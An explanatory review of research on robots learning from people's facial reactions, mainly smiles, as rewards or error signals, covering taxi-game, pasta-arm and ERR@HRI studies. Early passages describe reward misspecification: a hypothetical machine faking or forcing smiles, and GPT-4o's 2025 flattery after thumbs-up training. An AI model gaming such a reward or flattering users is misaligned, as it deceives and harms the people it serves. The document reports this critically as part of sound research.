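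The other designs differ in how easily they could mistake a smile for approval. Face valuing is the best protected, because the agent's reward comes from the button and the face only helps to predict it. If the agent made its user laugh while it held the wrong grip, she could still press the button, and the agent would learn to value acting on a laugh less. The robot car's maze reward protects it in a similar way in the long run. The simulated driving program has neither safeguard, since it steers towards predicted smiles and never sees another real face.

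In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected in a 2008 book chapter that such a machine might fill space with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that by then recognisers would be more accurate than people, and pictures would not fool them. Yudkowsky answered that accuracy on familiar examples is weak evidence of how a recogniser would judge the strange things a powerful machine could make to satisfy it. Hibbard's reply mostly addresses the risk that a recogniser would mistake pictures for people. A recogniser that accepted only real human faces would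 still reward a machine for making people smile by force or with drugs.

A smile can be the right goal for a robot meant to entertain. Li and colleagues mention two groups (Ritschel and André; Weber and colleagues) that shaped a robot's humour with a reward based on the audience's laughter and smiles. They also describe a tutoring robot by Gordon and colleagues, which worked with 34 preschool children over two months and combined how pleased and how engaged each child looked into a single reward. That robot was meant to teach, and a child can enjoy a lesson without learning anything from it.

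The second fault has since appeared in a widely used product that was trained on ratings rather than facial expressions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, because the updated model flattered people. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users gave a thumbs-up deliberately, unlike a nervous laugh, but they liked some answers that were not good for them.

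Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) gave faces a smaller role in training a language model in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback*. People had given each recorded conversation one overall rating, and a program divided that rating among the turns, guided by the listener's visible reactions. They then trained the language model on the resulting rewards. If a listener laughs politely through a conversation but rates it poorly, her laughter does not change the low rating, though it may cause the program to credit the wrong turns.

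Other researchers, Liu and colleagues among them, use the face to find a robot's mistakes rather than to give rewards.

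## A taxi game in which smiles did not track reward

Cui and colleagues filmed people watching a simulated taxi win and lose real money. The watchers smiled often, but their smiles were not closely tied to the gains or losses, so the researchers objected to treating every smile as positive feedback. They were still able to train a program that used the watchers' faces to rank the events by value more accurately than guessing would.

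### Paying people to want the taxi to succeed

In the game Robotaxi, a taxi drives around an eight-by-eight grid that contains up to two passengers, two roadblocks and two parked cars. It earns $6 for picking up a passenger and loses $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Nothing else changes its earnings. Whatever the taxi reaches disappears, and another of the same kind appears elsewhere two steps later.

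Seventeen people, most of them computer science students, each watched three rounds in an isolated room. They first drove the taxi in a practice round and then received $12 in poker chips. Leasing a taxi cost them $4 per round, and after each round the researchers added or removed chips according to what the taxi had earned. The leases used up the $12, so their final pay depended on the taxis and on a can-sorting robot that most of them also watched.

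The researchers paid people this way because, in most studies of faces and robots, an observer can't be sure whether someone who grins at a robot's failure disliked it. If the failure has just cost her $5, it is reasonable to assume she did, unless she enjoyed the crash more than she minded losing the money. The researchers can therefore compare each facial reaction with a gain or loss of known value. The payment determines what she wants, but she may still find a crash funny and laugh.

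The researchers made the taxi drive badly, hoping that breaking the watchers' expectations would draw more reactions. It chose at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. It chose again whenever it reached an object, and had a one in ten chance of choosing again at each step along the way. Because the three targets were equally likely, roughly a third of the events should have been gains and the rest losses.

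The researchers told the watchers only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes". Earlier research groups had asked people to teach with their facial expressions. Cui and colleagues believe their system was the first to learn from people who had not been told to teach or react. However, people who know that a camera is recording them may react more visibly than they otherwise would.

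### Smiles around gains and losses

Two of the researchers watched the recordings without seeing the game and marked the start and end of each smile, pout, eyebrow raise, eyebrow frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll. They then compared the start of each gesture with the times of the gains and losses.

Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but did not correlate strongly with gains or losses. Frowning eyebrows went with losses and nods with gains, and these events were most common about a second and a half before the gesture began. The gestures differed little between a $1 loss and a $5 loss. Reactions of all kinds tended to occur between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. They could come early because a watcher can see the taxi heading for a parked car.

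Losses were twice as common as gains, so if people had been equally likely to smile at either, about two thirds of their smiles at these events would have been at losses.

The evidence that smiles did not track reward is limited. Two of the study's authors annotated the gestures without training or measuring how well they agreed, because they needed the marks only to help train the program. Cui and colleagues compared gestures with events in histograms and gave no correlation coefficient, so a weak link between smiles and gains or losses remains possible. If a gain and a loss came close together, a smile could also have fallen near both, which would hide a link. The paper acknowledges that the result could be specific to its game.

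The dance teachers also frowned more often when the robot was wrong, but unlike the taxi watchers, they smiled and nodded more often at those times too. A nod at the taxi was easier to interpret than a nod at a whole dance sequence because each event in the taxi game took only a moment.

Nobody asked the watchers why they smiled. A taxi driving past a passenger and ramming a parked car is fairly funny, even at a cost of $5. Some of the smiles at gains presumably expressed pleasure, and other smiles may have had nothing to do with the event on the screen.

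### What six researchers could tell from the faces

The researchers had chosen the seven gestures after trying to do the program's job themselves. Each of the six authors watched one shortened round from every participant, with the participant's face shown beside the game. Coloured shapes replaced the taxi and the objects, so the authors couldn't tell which object was the passenger. They had to use the participant's reactions to rank the three kinds of object from most to least valuable.

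The authors scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Three objects make three pairs, so a single ranking can score only 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and random rankings average zero. The authors averaged 0.21, so they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best of them scored 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and the worst scored −0.18.

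Only the best-performing author's result was statistically significant after a correction for testing six people. Cui and colleagues conclude that the faces contained enough information to rank the rewards and that people differ in how well they can use it. The first conclusion is fair, though the authors knew that exactly one of the three objects was good, which gave them an advantage over an ordinary observer.

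### From a face to a ranking of rewards

The program that Cui and colleagues built does not label a face as happy or sad. It estimates which kind of event the watcher has just seen, and from many such estimates it works out what each object is worth:

1. OpenFace measures the watcher's action units and head position in every frame of video.
2. The program subtracts the head's recent average position, because people sit in different places. It then applies a Fourier transform, which breaks a movement down into its frequencies, so that the rhythm of a nod or a head shake stands out.
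3. It merges neighbouring frames and collects 13 merged frames in a row, starting at the moment of the event.
4. A neural network turns these measurements into three probabilities: that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5.
5. The program uses the probabilities to update its belief about which object has which value.

The researchers chose the length of the window by testing many settings, including windows that started before the event. The best window covered only the time after the event, so the program does not use any wince that comes before a crash, and it must wait for the reaction before making an estimate.

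During training, the network also had to predict the gestures the annotators had marked, and it received an additional penalty for mistaking a gain for a loss or the reverse. Cui and colleagues deliberately gave it no information about the game, so that the same mapping could work with a different task.

Here is an example of the last step. Three objects and three values allow six rankings, and the program starts by giving each a probability of about 17%. Suppose the taxi hits a parked car, and from the watcher's face the network estimates a probability of 0.45 for −5, 0.35 for −1 and 0.20 for +6. The program multiplies each ranking's probability by the network's probability for the value that ranking gives parked cars. Next the taxi picks up a passenger, and the network estimates 0.50 for +6, 0.30 for −1 and 0.20 for −5. The program multiplies again and rescales the results to sum to one.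 The correct ranking then has a probability of 32%, and the next most likely, which swaps the two losses, has 25%.

In this invented example, the probability of the correct ranking nearly doubled even though neither estimate was confident. Weak evidence adds up over a round as long as the errors vary from one event to the next. If a watcher always looks pleased when the taxi crashes, the same error repeats and accumulates along with the evidence.

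The researchers tested the program on one round per watcher, which they had kept out of training. Its rankings were significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024), and remained so when they trained it without the hand-marked gestures (p = 0.0207). But in a separate test on the rounds that the six authors had judged, it generally did badly with the people whose faces the authors had also found hard to interpret.

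Cui and colleagues also tested whether the program could recover from a wrong initial belief. It found the true ranking from four of six starting points. It had the most trouble when it began with a strong belief in the ranking that swapped the roadblock and the parked car, which is unsurprising because people reacted so similarly to both losses. The swap matters little in this game, since the taxi should avoid both.

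### Friends at home and a can-sorting robot

The next test used live reactions from new people. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited ten friends and ran the sessions in homes, without payment or a practice round. The taxi updated the probability of each ranking after each event and drove as if the most likely one were true.

The program earned more than a taxi driving at random would in nine of the ten sessions. In seven sessions, the ranking it rated most likely at the end made passengers the most valuable object. Two of the six possible rankings do this, so the chance of seven or more such results by luck is about 2%. The program's belief settled firmly on those two rankings in only three sessions, so it often drove sensibly while still quite uncertain.

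A taxi that learns this way can correct an early mistake more easily than an agent that counts only smiles. If it wrongly favours parked cars, it keeps hitting them, and each frown lowers the probability that they are worth +6.

Fourteen of the original watchers also saw a robotic arm put objects into a recycling bin. They earned $2 for each can and lost $1 for anything else. Cui and colleagues adapted the taxi mapping to produce a single score for how positive a face looked, then averaged the scores over each of eight recorded arm movements and across everyone who watched it. The ranking of the movements by average score correlated with their ranking by true value (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). The three highest-scoring movements all involved a can, and the lowest-scoring one involved a white box.

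This result is encouraging because the arm looks nothing like the taxi. But the mapping had already trained on the same people's faces, so the test shows transfer to a new task, not to new people. The published test result also pools several people's reactions, whereas a household robot may have only one face to learn from and must decide before that person has seen it fail many times.

### Learning from faces when smiles carry no information

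A mapping that gave points only for smiles would have learned nothing from the taxi watchers if they smiled equally often at gains and losses. The neural network had other signals, and frowns and nods alone may explain its success. Head movement and the face both helped, since versions of the network given only one made worse predictions than the version given both.

A smile can also be useful in combination with another movement, even if neither is informative alone. In an invented example, people smile at 40 of every 100 gains and 40 of every 100 losses, and they raise their eyebrows equally often. At gains, however, the two always come together, while at losses they never do:

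| Reaction | Out of 100 gains | Out of 100 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Smile and raised eyebrows | 40 | 0 |
| Smile only | 0 | 40 |
| Raised eyebrows only | 0 | 40 |
| Neither | 60 | 20 |

A rule that adds up points for each movement gives gains and losses the same average score, whatever the points are, but a network with a hidden layer can learn to treat a smile with raised eyebrows as a gain and a smile alone as a loss. Timing could also distinguish smiles, as it may have done for the frustrated and delighted students at MIT. Cui and colleagues did not examine whether their network used smiles in these ways, so combinations of movements are only a possible explanation for its success.

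The taxi's belief about objects also gives some protection. The taxi tries to reach whatever it believes people value and uses a smile only as evidence about the object it has just hit, so it gains nothing by trying to make the watcher smile. This protection fails if she reacts to crashes the way the original watchers reacted to gains. The taxi would then assign a higher probability to parked cars being valuable and seek them out, and unlike the museum visitors with their keys, she would have no button to correct it.

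Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may change them to manipulate it, which would matter for a robot in a busy hospital corridor, for example. They also warn that a mapping from reactions may work less well for people unlike those in its training data. The sample of 17 young people, nearly all of whom had studied AI or knew something about it, was narrow.

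### What happened earlier in the interaction

The taxi mapping uses only 13 merged frames and nothing from before them. Candon and colleagues argue that programs of this kind need to take the whole interaction into account. Their REACT data sets contain about 864 minutes of people playing Space Invaders with the NAO robot and about 160 minutes of people sitting for the robot photographer. Unlike the taxi watchers, the people in REACT had a task of their own. They also judged the robot deliberately, with key presses during the game or ratings during the photography session, so researchers can compare a person's facial expressions with that person's opinion of the robot's behaviour.

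Reactions in both data sets faded as the sessions went on. In the photography sessions, the robot performed four actions before each photograph. People's faces moved more from the first action to the fourth, and this pattern repeated with each photograph. People may have been getting ready to smile for the camera, and some of the robot's actions were instructions to smile. A program that analyzed only reactions to the fourth action could mistake a posed smile for approval of that action.

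Candon and colleagues measured the total movement of all facial action units, which combines smiles with frowns. They did not test whether a program given the history would predict people's judgements better, so their results are evidence that reactions change, but only indirect evidence that the history would improve predictions.

Whether reactions strengthen or weaken over repeated failures also varies between situations. Liu and colleagues started from earlier findings that reactions grow stronger when a robot fails repeatedly, going from confusion to raised eyebrows, pursed lips and an impatient tone. Their programs, each trained on a single person, identified which failure in a series the person was reacting to with an average accuracy of 84.1%, though shuffling the video frames probably inflated this figure too. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry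 sorting task*, however, reactions mostly weakened with repetition. A robot therefore can't assume that later reactions are weaker and raise their scores by a fixed amount.

Comparing each smile with the person's recent average would correct for a gradual decline in smiling. But if the owner of the broken cup smiled less because the robot had become clumsier, the correction would hide what the robot needed to learn.

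Stiber and colleagues found that people in the hallway reacted to companions, phones and their surroundings as well as to the robot, and that groups produced more relevant signals but also more irrelevant ones. The people watching the taxi game sat in an isolated room with their attention on the game, which Cui and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Matching faces to people's own ratings

When researchers can't pay people for a robot's successes, they can ask for their opinions and compare the answers with their facial expressions. Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) did this with computer-generated images in *FERGI*. Thirty-three people wrote descriptions, watched a program generate images from them and looked at each image for five seconds while a webcam recorded their faces. They then rated the image from 1 to 7 and ticked any emotions they had felt. The data set covers 2,827 images.

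Stronger smiles (AU12) went with higher ratings, but the correlation was only about 0.08. Smiling correlated more with how extreme the rating was (0.14), so people tended to smile more at images they rated very high or very low than at middling ones. Lowered eyebrows (AU4) correlated more strongly with ratings, at −0.18.

The smile was a weak sign of satisfaction because people also smiled when they were amused. AU12 was clearly stronger when people said an image had amused them, and clearly weaker when it had disappointed them. Feng and colleagues do not list AU12 among the movements reliably linked to satisfaction, which went with less lowering of the eyebrows. Someone who asks for a picture of a horse and gets one with five legs may be amused without being satisfied.

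Feng and colleagues trained a small network on 12 action units to predict which of two images a person preferred, and tested it only on people who were not in the training data. Its predictions were right 59% of the time. Programs that used only the images and descriptions were right 65.8% of the time when combined, and adding facial data raised this to 68.6%. The facial data helped most when a person reacted very differently to the two images. Like the taxi watchers, the participants knew that a camera was recording them, so their expressions may not have been entirely spontaneous.

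The same approach gives a modest gain in interactive tasks. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) describes an experiment that Candon and her colleagues first published in 2023, in which 194 people played Space Invaders online with a computer-controlled partner that came to help either early or only after finishing its own side. Afterwards, 60% said they preferred late help, 26% preferred early help, and the rest had no preference.

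Candon compared programs using macro F1, which averages performance over the three answers, so a program can't score well by always choosing the most popular one. Always choosing late help scored 0.25. The best program that used only people's survey answers about the games and their partner scored 0.52. Adding data from their faces, eyes and heads raised the best score to 0.56, and adding information about what had happened in the game raised it to 0.60. One of the four types of program did worse with the nonverbal data, and Candon reports the best result from many combinations of inputs, so the true gain may be smaller.

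The most useful facial measurements were blinks, raised outer eyebrows, lowered lip corners and stretched lips. AU12, the raising of the lip corners in a smile, was not among the main ones. Three survey answers, including how much the person liked the partner's behaviour, were more important than any of the facial measurements.

The base-rate problem also arises when researchers collect ratings. In the Space Invaders games with NAO, 83.5% of people's deliberate feedback was positive. A program that called every face approving would have been right about five times out of six at those moments without learning anything. To find out how much smiles help predict the feedback, a researcher would have to compare how often people smiled before positive and negative key presses, as with gains and losses in the taxi game.

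*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals instead of facial expressions, turning them into rewards for a simulated robotic arm that had to move objects around obstacles. The arm did much better than one that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as one with a detailed reward written by hand by engineers. Brain signals avoid the ambiguity of a smile, but they need the same check against what people want, because a response to a surprising action would not necessarily mean disapproval.

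Candon's latest system learns from people's physical actions during a shared task, such as making a pizza, together with their deliberate feedback. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (2026), researchers instead used people's movements to predict their ratings of a robot that guided them through a virtual warehouse. The program paused at random moments to ask how competent the robot seemed and how clear its intentions were. Each prediction used eight seconds of positions and directions. The researchers also had ratings of how surprising the robot's behaviour was, but left them out because surprise can be good or bad depending on the context.

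## Systems that read smiles as signs of robot error

Some researchers have set their programs the easier task of detecting a robot's mistake from a person's face, rather than judging approval. Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (human–robot interaction) that, among people, a bystander's confusion, smirk or giggle can alert someone that something unexpected has happened. The owner's laugh at the broken cup is useful evidence for such a program, but a pleased smile when the robot puts a cup down safely can mislead it.

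### From marked errors to an alarm

Researchers usually build an error detector in four steps:

- They film people while a robot works, and coders mark when each error, or each visible reaction to an error, starts and ends.
- Software such as OpenFace measures the face and head. Some groups add measurements of the voice or the words.
- A classifier learns from the marked recordings to tell error moments from other moments.
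- A rule combines the classifier's judgements over the last few seconds and decides whether to raise an alarm.

Requiring more "error" labels before an alarm reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose a program classifies a face three times a second and wrongly labels 10% of ordinary moments as errors, at random. If three "error" labels among the last 11 set off the alarm, about 9% of ordinary stretches of that length will do so by chance. If the rule requires six, only about 0.03% will, but the program will need about two seconds of reaction, instead of one, to detect a real error.

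The stricter rule helps less than this calculation suggests because real misjudgements do not come at random. It filters out a twitch that lasts a fraction of a second, but a broad smile at a successful delivery can last several seconds and will still count as a sign of error.

### An arm that drops the pasta

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, filmed 23 people who thought they were programming a robotic arm to unpack pasta boxes from a crate, though the researchers had fixed every movement in advance. The arm put the first box in its place and dropped the second. Each participant had already watched it complete a practice task without mistakes, so that its movements would no longer be new to them. The experimenter stayed out of the room.

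On average, people's faces began to change half a second after the drop and took about 12 seconds to return to normal. The coders timed the first visible change of any kind, so these figures do not show whether laughter came early or late in the reaction.

Sixteen of the 17 action units that OpenFace measured differed significantly in strength between error moments and other moments. AU12 was one of them, but Stiber and colleagues do not give the size or direction of its difference. The exception was AU4, the lowered brow, which had been a good sign of a mistake in the dance lessons. People watching an arm they believe they have taught may also frown in concentration while it works well. The tests treated thousands of video moments from 23 people as separate observations, so even tiny differences would have been significant.

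A small neural network classified the face three times a second. The program raised an alarm when the network's classifications over 3.67 seconds, weighted by its confidence, added up to at least six. In tests on data held out from training, the program detected every drop, typically about 3.3 seconds late. Most of that delay was the time needed to gather enough evidence.

The system also raised 0.61 false alarms per session, or roughly one every two minutes, since sessions lasted just over a minute. With one real error per session, about 62% of the alarms were correct. If the robot made one error an hour and the false alarms continued at the same rate, only about 3% would be correct. People might smile less at a familiar robot, which would reduce false alarms.

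Those results leave out four participants. Two showed no visible reaction, and the program missed the error both times. The other two reacted strongly even to the robot picking things up, and each set off two false alarms.

Every false alarm came from a reaction to something else the robot had done, such as placing an object correctly or working properly after an error. One pair of photographs shows a participant with much the same expression when the arm successfully puts a pipe in a bin and when it pushes the bin with the pipe. Stiber and colleagues conclude that their program needs context to distinguish reactions to good actions from reactions to bad ones.

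The detector can mistake a pleased smile for a sign of robot error because of how its training data was labeled. Coders marked the moments when people reacted to the drop, so the network learned to separate reacting faces from resting ones. A grin and a grimace both differ from a resting face, so a smile at a mistake can help the network detect the error, but a pleased smile can cause a false alarm.

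The researchers then tried the program on five new people and a new task, sorting pipes and joints into bins, with errors that mostly differed from the drop. It missed four of 15 errors and took about six seconds to detect the others, nearly twice as long as before. When they trained it on one round from each person and tested it on the same person's other rounds, the delay fell by 0.74 seconds. The gain is small and the sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the evidence that each person reacts to failures in their own way.

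### Bystanders at their webcams

The participants in the pasta study had worked with the robot, but Bremers and colleagues were interested in bystanders. They showed people 46 short videos, mostly from YouTube, of which 40 showed a person or a robot failing and six showed someone completing a task. Participants watched at home while their webcams recorded them. After dropping people who quit early or whose recordings were too poor, the researchers had 2,452 reaction videos from 54 people.

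Some viewers smiled and laughed at the failures, while others looked worried. Reactions to the same video differed in kind and strength, and the same person reacted differently to different videos. When viewers could see a failure coming, as when a robot rocked back and forth before it fell, their reactions began before the fall and built up slowly. Some people never reacted. The researchers present these as general impressions and do not count smiles or time laughter.

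Their program, BADNet, received single webcam images rather than action units, so it had no separate score for smiling. They labelled the images in three ways and trained one version on each:

| How the researchers labelled the images | F1 on people in the training data | Accuracy on people it had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, according to whether the face showed a reaction | 95% | No better than chance |
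| By whether the video showed a failure or a successful task | 95% | 64% on average |
| By whether the image came before or after the failure | 90% | No better than chance |

The scores in the first column are probably far too high, because the program was trained on other images of the same people, some perhaps nearly identical to the test images. The second column is more relevant to a robot that meets a stranger, but it covers only four people, each left out of training in turn. The best version reached 86% for one of them.

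The six successful tasks are also a weak comparison, because a detector could separate dull videos from surprising ones without learning anything about failure. Bremers and colleagues acknowledge that a better data set would need reactions to things other than failure, which would include smiles at a success.

In 2026 the third edition of ERR@HRI, a public contest to detect errors from people's behaviour, used the same recordings. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, gave research teams raw video from 45 of the participants and tested on nine people whose recordings were not in the training set. The organisers' own program had a macro F1 of 0.502, where always answering "failure" would have scored about 0.46. Its published scores are consistent with labelling 259 of 283 failure videos (92%) as failures, but also 39 of the 43 successful ones (91%), a likelihood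 ratio of almost exactly one.

For the contest's second task, 29 people watched clips that stopped just before something went well or badly, and predicted the outcome. A program then had to work out each person's prediction from about two seconds of video of their face. The organisers' program scored 0.564, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Three teams submitted valid entries and each beat the organisers in at least one task, but the organisers do not publish the winning scores.

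### Robots that talk

Dimosthenis Kontogiorgos and colleagues studied people's reactions to Furhat, a talking robot that made errors while teaching them to cook. According to Bremers and colleagues, the group's 2021 program detected conversational failures with up to 77% accuracy from measurements of the voice and face, but it had trouble with new settings and with telling types of failure apart. The 77% figure combines voice and face, so it doesn't show how much smiles contributed.

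The first ERR@HRI contest used about 700 minutes of recordings of a robot that coached 23 employees in positive psychology exercises at their workplace over four weeks (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, 2024). Two annotators marked the robot's mistakes, such as interrupting or failing to answer, and moments when the person looked awkward, meaning confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable. A third label, "interaction rupture", covered any time with a mistake, awkwardness or both.

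Based on the total times for the three labels, people looked awkward during about 35% of the time in which the robot was making a mistake and about 14% of the rest. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, close to the ratios for smiles and frowns in the dance study. The awkwardness label probably covered puzzled frowns as well as embarrassed smiles. The annotators could also see the robot's mistakes, and may have looked more carefully for discomfort when one occurred.

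The organisers trained their own programs on facial action units, voice and body posture, and tested them on five new people. Their program for detecting robot mistakes was right 71% of the time. Always answering "no mistake" would have been right 83% of the time, because mistakes took up only 17% of the test sessions. The program did better than this constant answer on macro F1, scoring 0.54 compared with about 0.45. Spitale and colleagues describe the results as slightly above chance.

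The 2025 contest, described in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), used 16 hours of recordings of 42 people talking with a social robot or a voice assistant. Both ran on language models, and people used them for tasks such as planning a trip or debating capital punishment. The organisers' program combined facial action units, head position, voice and words in three-second windows. Tested on five new people, it found 39.5% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms. These figures and its F1 score of 0.24 are consistent with 34 errors found out of 86, or nearly five false alarms for every error found.

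The contest also scored programs on detecting when users tried to correct the machine. The organisers' program found 29% of these moments, with 97 false alarms. That is consistent with finding nine out of 31, or about 11 false alarms for each moment found. Two teams did better than the organisers on the contest's tasks. Because the programs used hundreds of measurements together, the results do not show what effect AU12 had, if any.

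### Who decides that something went wrong

Cao and colleagues used two sets of labels because a machine can make an error without bothering anyone. Their coders marked 414 departures from the system's intended behaviour, but only 224 errors from the user's point of view. The gap depended on the machine and the task. In debates, the counts were 85 and 82 for the social robot, and 88 and 27 for the voice assistant.

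The coders also inferred the user's point of view. They counted an error when the user interrupted in a way that seemed meant to correct the machine. If a user laughed at a silly answer and let it pass, the coders would not have counted an error, even though the user may have noticed it. A detector trained on these labels could learn to treat amusement as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) argue in *Should robots display what they hear?* that an action becomes a mistake only when the people involved treat it as one. They write that in most research on robot failures, the researcher instead defines the errors from outside.

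Rudaz and Licoppe analyse two recordings from a Paris science museum, where visitors met a Pepper robot whose chest tablet displayed the words it had recognised. Participants accepted something the robot did or said as a fitting response until they read the transcript and saw that it had misheard them. They then treated the same behaviour, even a handshake, as a failure.

Laughter can hide mishearing in conversations between people too. Rudaz and Licoppe point out that someone in a noisy room may laugh at the right moment without hearing any of a joke, and the conversation continues normally.

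For a detector, the objection is partly about timing. If coders mark the error when the robot mishears, the training data will pair it with the visitor's contented face. If they mark it when the visitor reads the screen, the label will match the visitor's reaction, but the robot may attribute the error to whatever it is doing at that moment. Two recordings cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that the robot's behaviour alone is not enough to determine when an error occurred.

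The same problem occurs with ordinary machines. Some people in the university hallway thought the coffee robot was making errors when it gripped cups tightly, took two cups at once so they would not be too hot to hold, or pulled hard on the capsule dispenser, though all three were intended. Some of its real errors began when a customer tried to help and did the wrong thing.

Researchers respond in two ways to the gap between a robot's judgement of an error and a person's. In their earlier review, Bremers and colleagues point out that people can recognise errors that the robot cannot. Systems watch faces to detect those errors, so it is no surprise that the two judgements differ. The other response is to ask people. The 2026 contest's organisers labelled the clips in their second task with each viewer's own prediction, regardless of what happened next. Asking gives better labels for training,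 but someone still has to choose which moments to ask about.

### Checking with the person

A robot can also ask at the moment it suspects a mistake. The robotic arm in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" when a person's face or words suggest an error and the arm is moving or has moved within the last three seconds. It never asks directly whether it has made a mistake. If the person reports no problem, the program temporarily needs stronger evidence from the face before it asks again.

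This arrangement suits the owner of the cup, because her laugh would stop the arm and her answer would show whether she was laughing at the accident or from pleasure. Her answer is also evaluative feedback. The arm used such answers only to adjust its sensitivity, but Stiber and colleagues suggest that later systems should learn from them.

In one test, 28 people built a bench with a robot arm's help and then told it how to pack food and office supplies. Half used a version that monitored their reactions, and the other half had to report errors themselves. In the assembly task, both versions eventually dealt with every error, but the monitoring version detected them after 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 for the other. In the packing task, the monitoring version detected every error and the other detected 92%.

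Facial reactions contributed less to error detection than the overall result suggests. In the assembly task, they triggered about 23% of the detections and speech reactions triggered about 15%. People reported the remaining errors aloud. In the packing task, facial reactions triggered about 46%, although the program had learned from people doing an assembly task. Detections from faces and speech reactions in the packing task averaged 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.0 for spoken reports. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that watching faces was faster. People who used the watching arm also reported errors sooner than the other group, so part of its advantage came from their behaviour, not the detector.

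Participants were more satisfied with how the watching arm handled errors, and they did not mind its unnecessary questions. One said they felt uncomfortable telling a robot it had made a mistake and were relieved when it noticed by itself. The same reluctance could lead a polite person to tell the arm that everything was fine even if it wasn't. Stiber and colleagues count the errors the arm found but not the times it interrupted unnecessarily, and each person used it for only one session.

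Laboratory errors are also unusually frequent and inconsequential for the people who see them. Someone who sees an unfamiliar robot drop a box of pasta loses nothing, and someone watching a YouTube clip of a robot falling over has even less at stake. Amusement is therefore likely to be more common in the training data than in a kitchen where the owner has to sweep up the pieces. In *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures*, Kontogiorgos (2023) criticises researchers for studying robots mostly in controlled settings and overlooking how imperfect everyday users are.

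The hallway study is the best check on this. People reacted visibly to 42 of the coffee robot's 43 errors, which is encouraging. But Stiber and colleagues found that the first reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error first became noticeable, compared with half a second for the dropped pasta. The delays varied very widely, and a few slow reactions probably account for much of the average. People were on their phones during 38% of the interactions.

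A person may not laugh at a robot's error until the robot has started another action. In one case, a robot dropped a coffee capsule, went through the motion of putting it in the machine, closed the lid and brewed a cup of hot water. If someone laughed at the hot water, a detector that linked the laugh to the robot's last movement would wrongly identify the brewing as the error instead of the drop.

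Other behaviour, especially stepping in to help, was a better sign of the coffee robot's errors than smiling. People looked shocked after 23% of the errors and at other times in 3% of the interactions. They stepped in to help the robot in 44% of the errors and froze in 14%, and they did neither at any other time.

### How bad the error was

A robot that detects an error also needs to judge how severe it is, since it should respond differently to a mispronounced word and a pan fire. People's reactions carry some information about severity. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) cite Stiber and Huang (2020) and Kontogiorgos and colleagues as evidence that the severity of an error influences how people respond. Kontogiorgos and colleagues also found that severe errors may reduce people's trust in a robot.

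The pipe-sorting test allows a rough comparison, because its five participants rated how severe each error was on a scale from one to seven:

| Type of error | Average severity rating | Length of reaction | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping an object or hitting a bin | 4.0 | 7.5 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Putting an object in the wrong place | 3.8 | 8.9 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Failing to pick up a new object | 4.6 | 13.8 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

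The errors that people rated worst drew the longest reactions, but the program was slowest to detect them. Of the other two types, the milder one drew the longer reaction, so reaction length did not consistently rise with severity. With five people and ratings this close together, the differences could easily be chance. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) left automatic classification of severity to future work.

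In the hallway, reactions became more explicit as errors caused further trouble. Twenty-two errors went uncorrected at first, and 64% of those drew further reactions. One customer said "Oh no" and then explained that the machine could not brew without a capsule. A robot can learn much more about the damage from words like these than from the first smile.

A smile doesn't clearly show how severe a robot's error is. A review by Bremers and colleagues cites work by Keltner and Buswell in which breaking a convention, as opposed to a moral rule, draws amusement from observers rather than sympathy. On that evidence, a laugh would suggest a minor error. But people who watched distressing films in Ansfield's experiment smiled most when they were most upset, so a strong smile could also follow a frightening error.

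The arm that asked questions apologised and ran a recovery routine the researchers had written in advance, without trying to judge how serious the failure was. Nine participants said in interviews that a robot should take less initiative when the stakes were high, the recovery was complicated or the task was a service to the user. To follow that advice, a robot would have to assess the stakes before it looked at anyone's face, for instance by recognising that it had dropped a glass and not a sponge.
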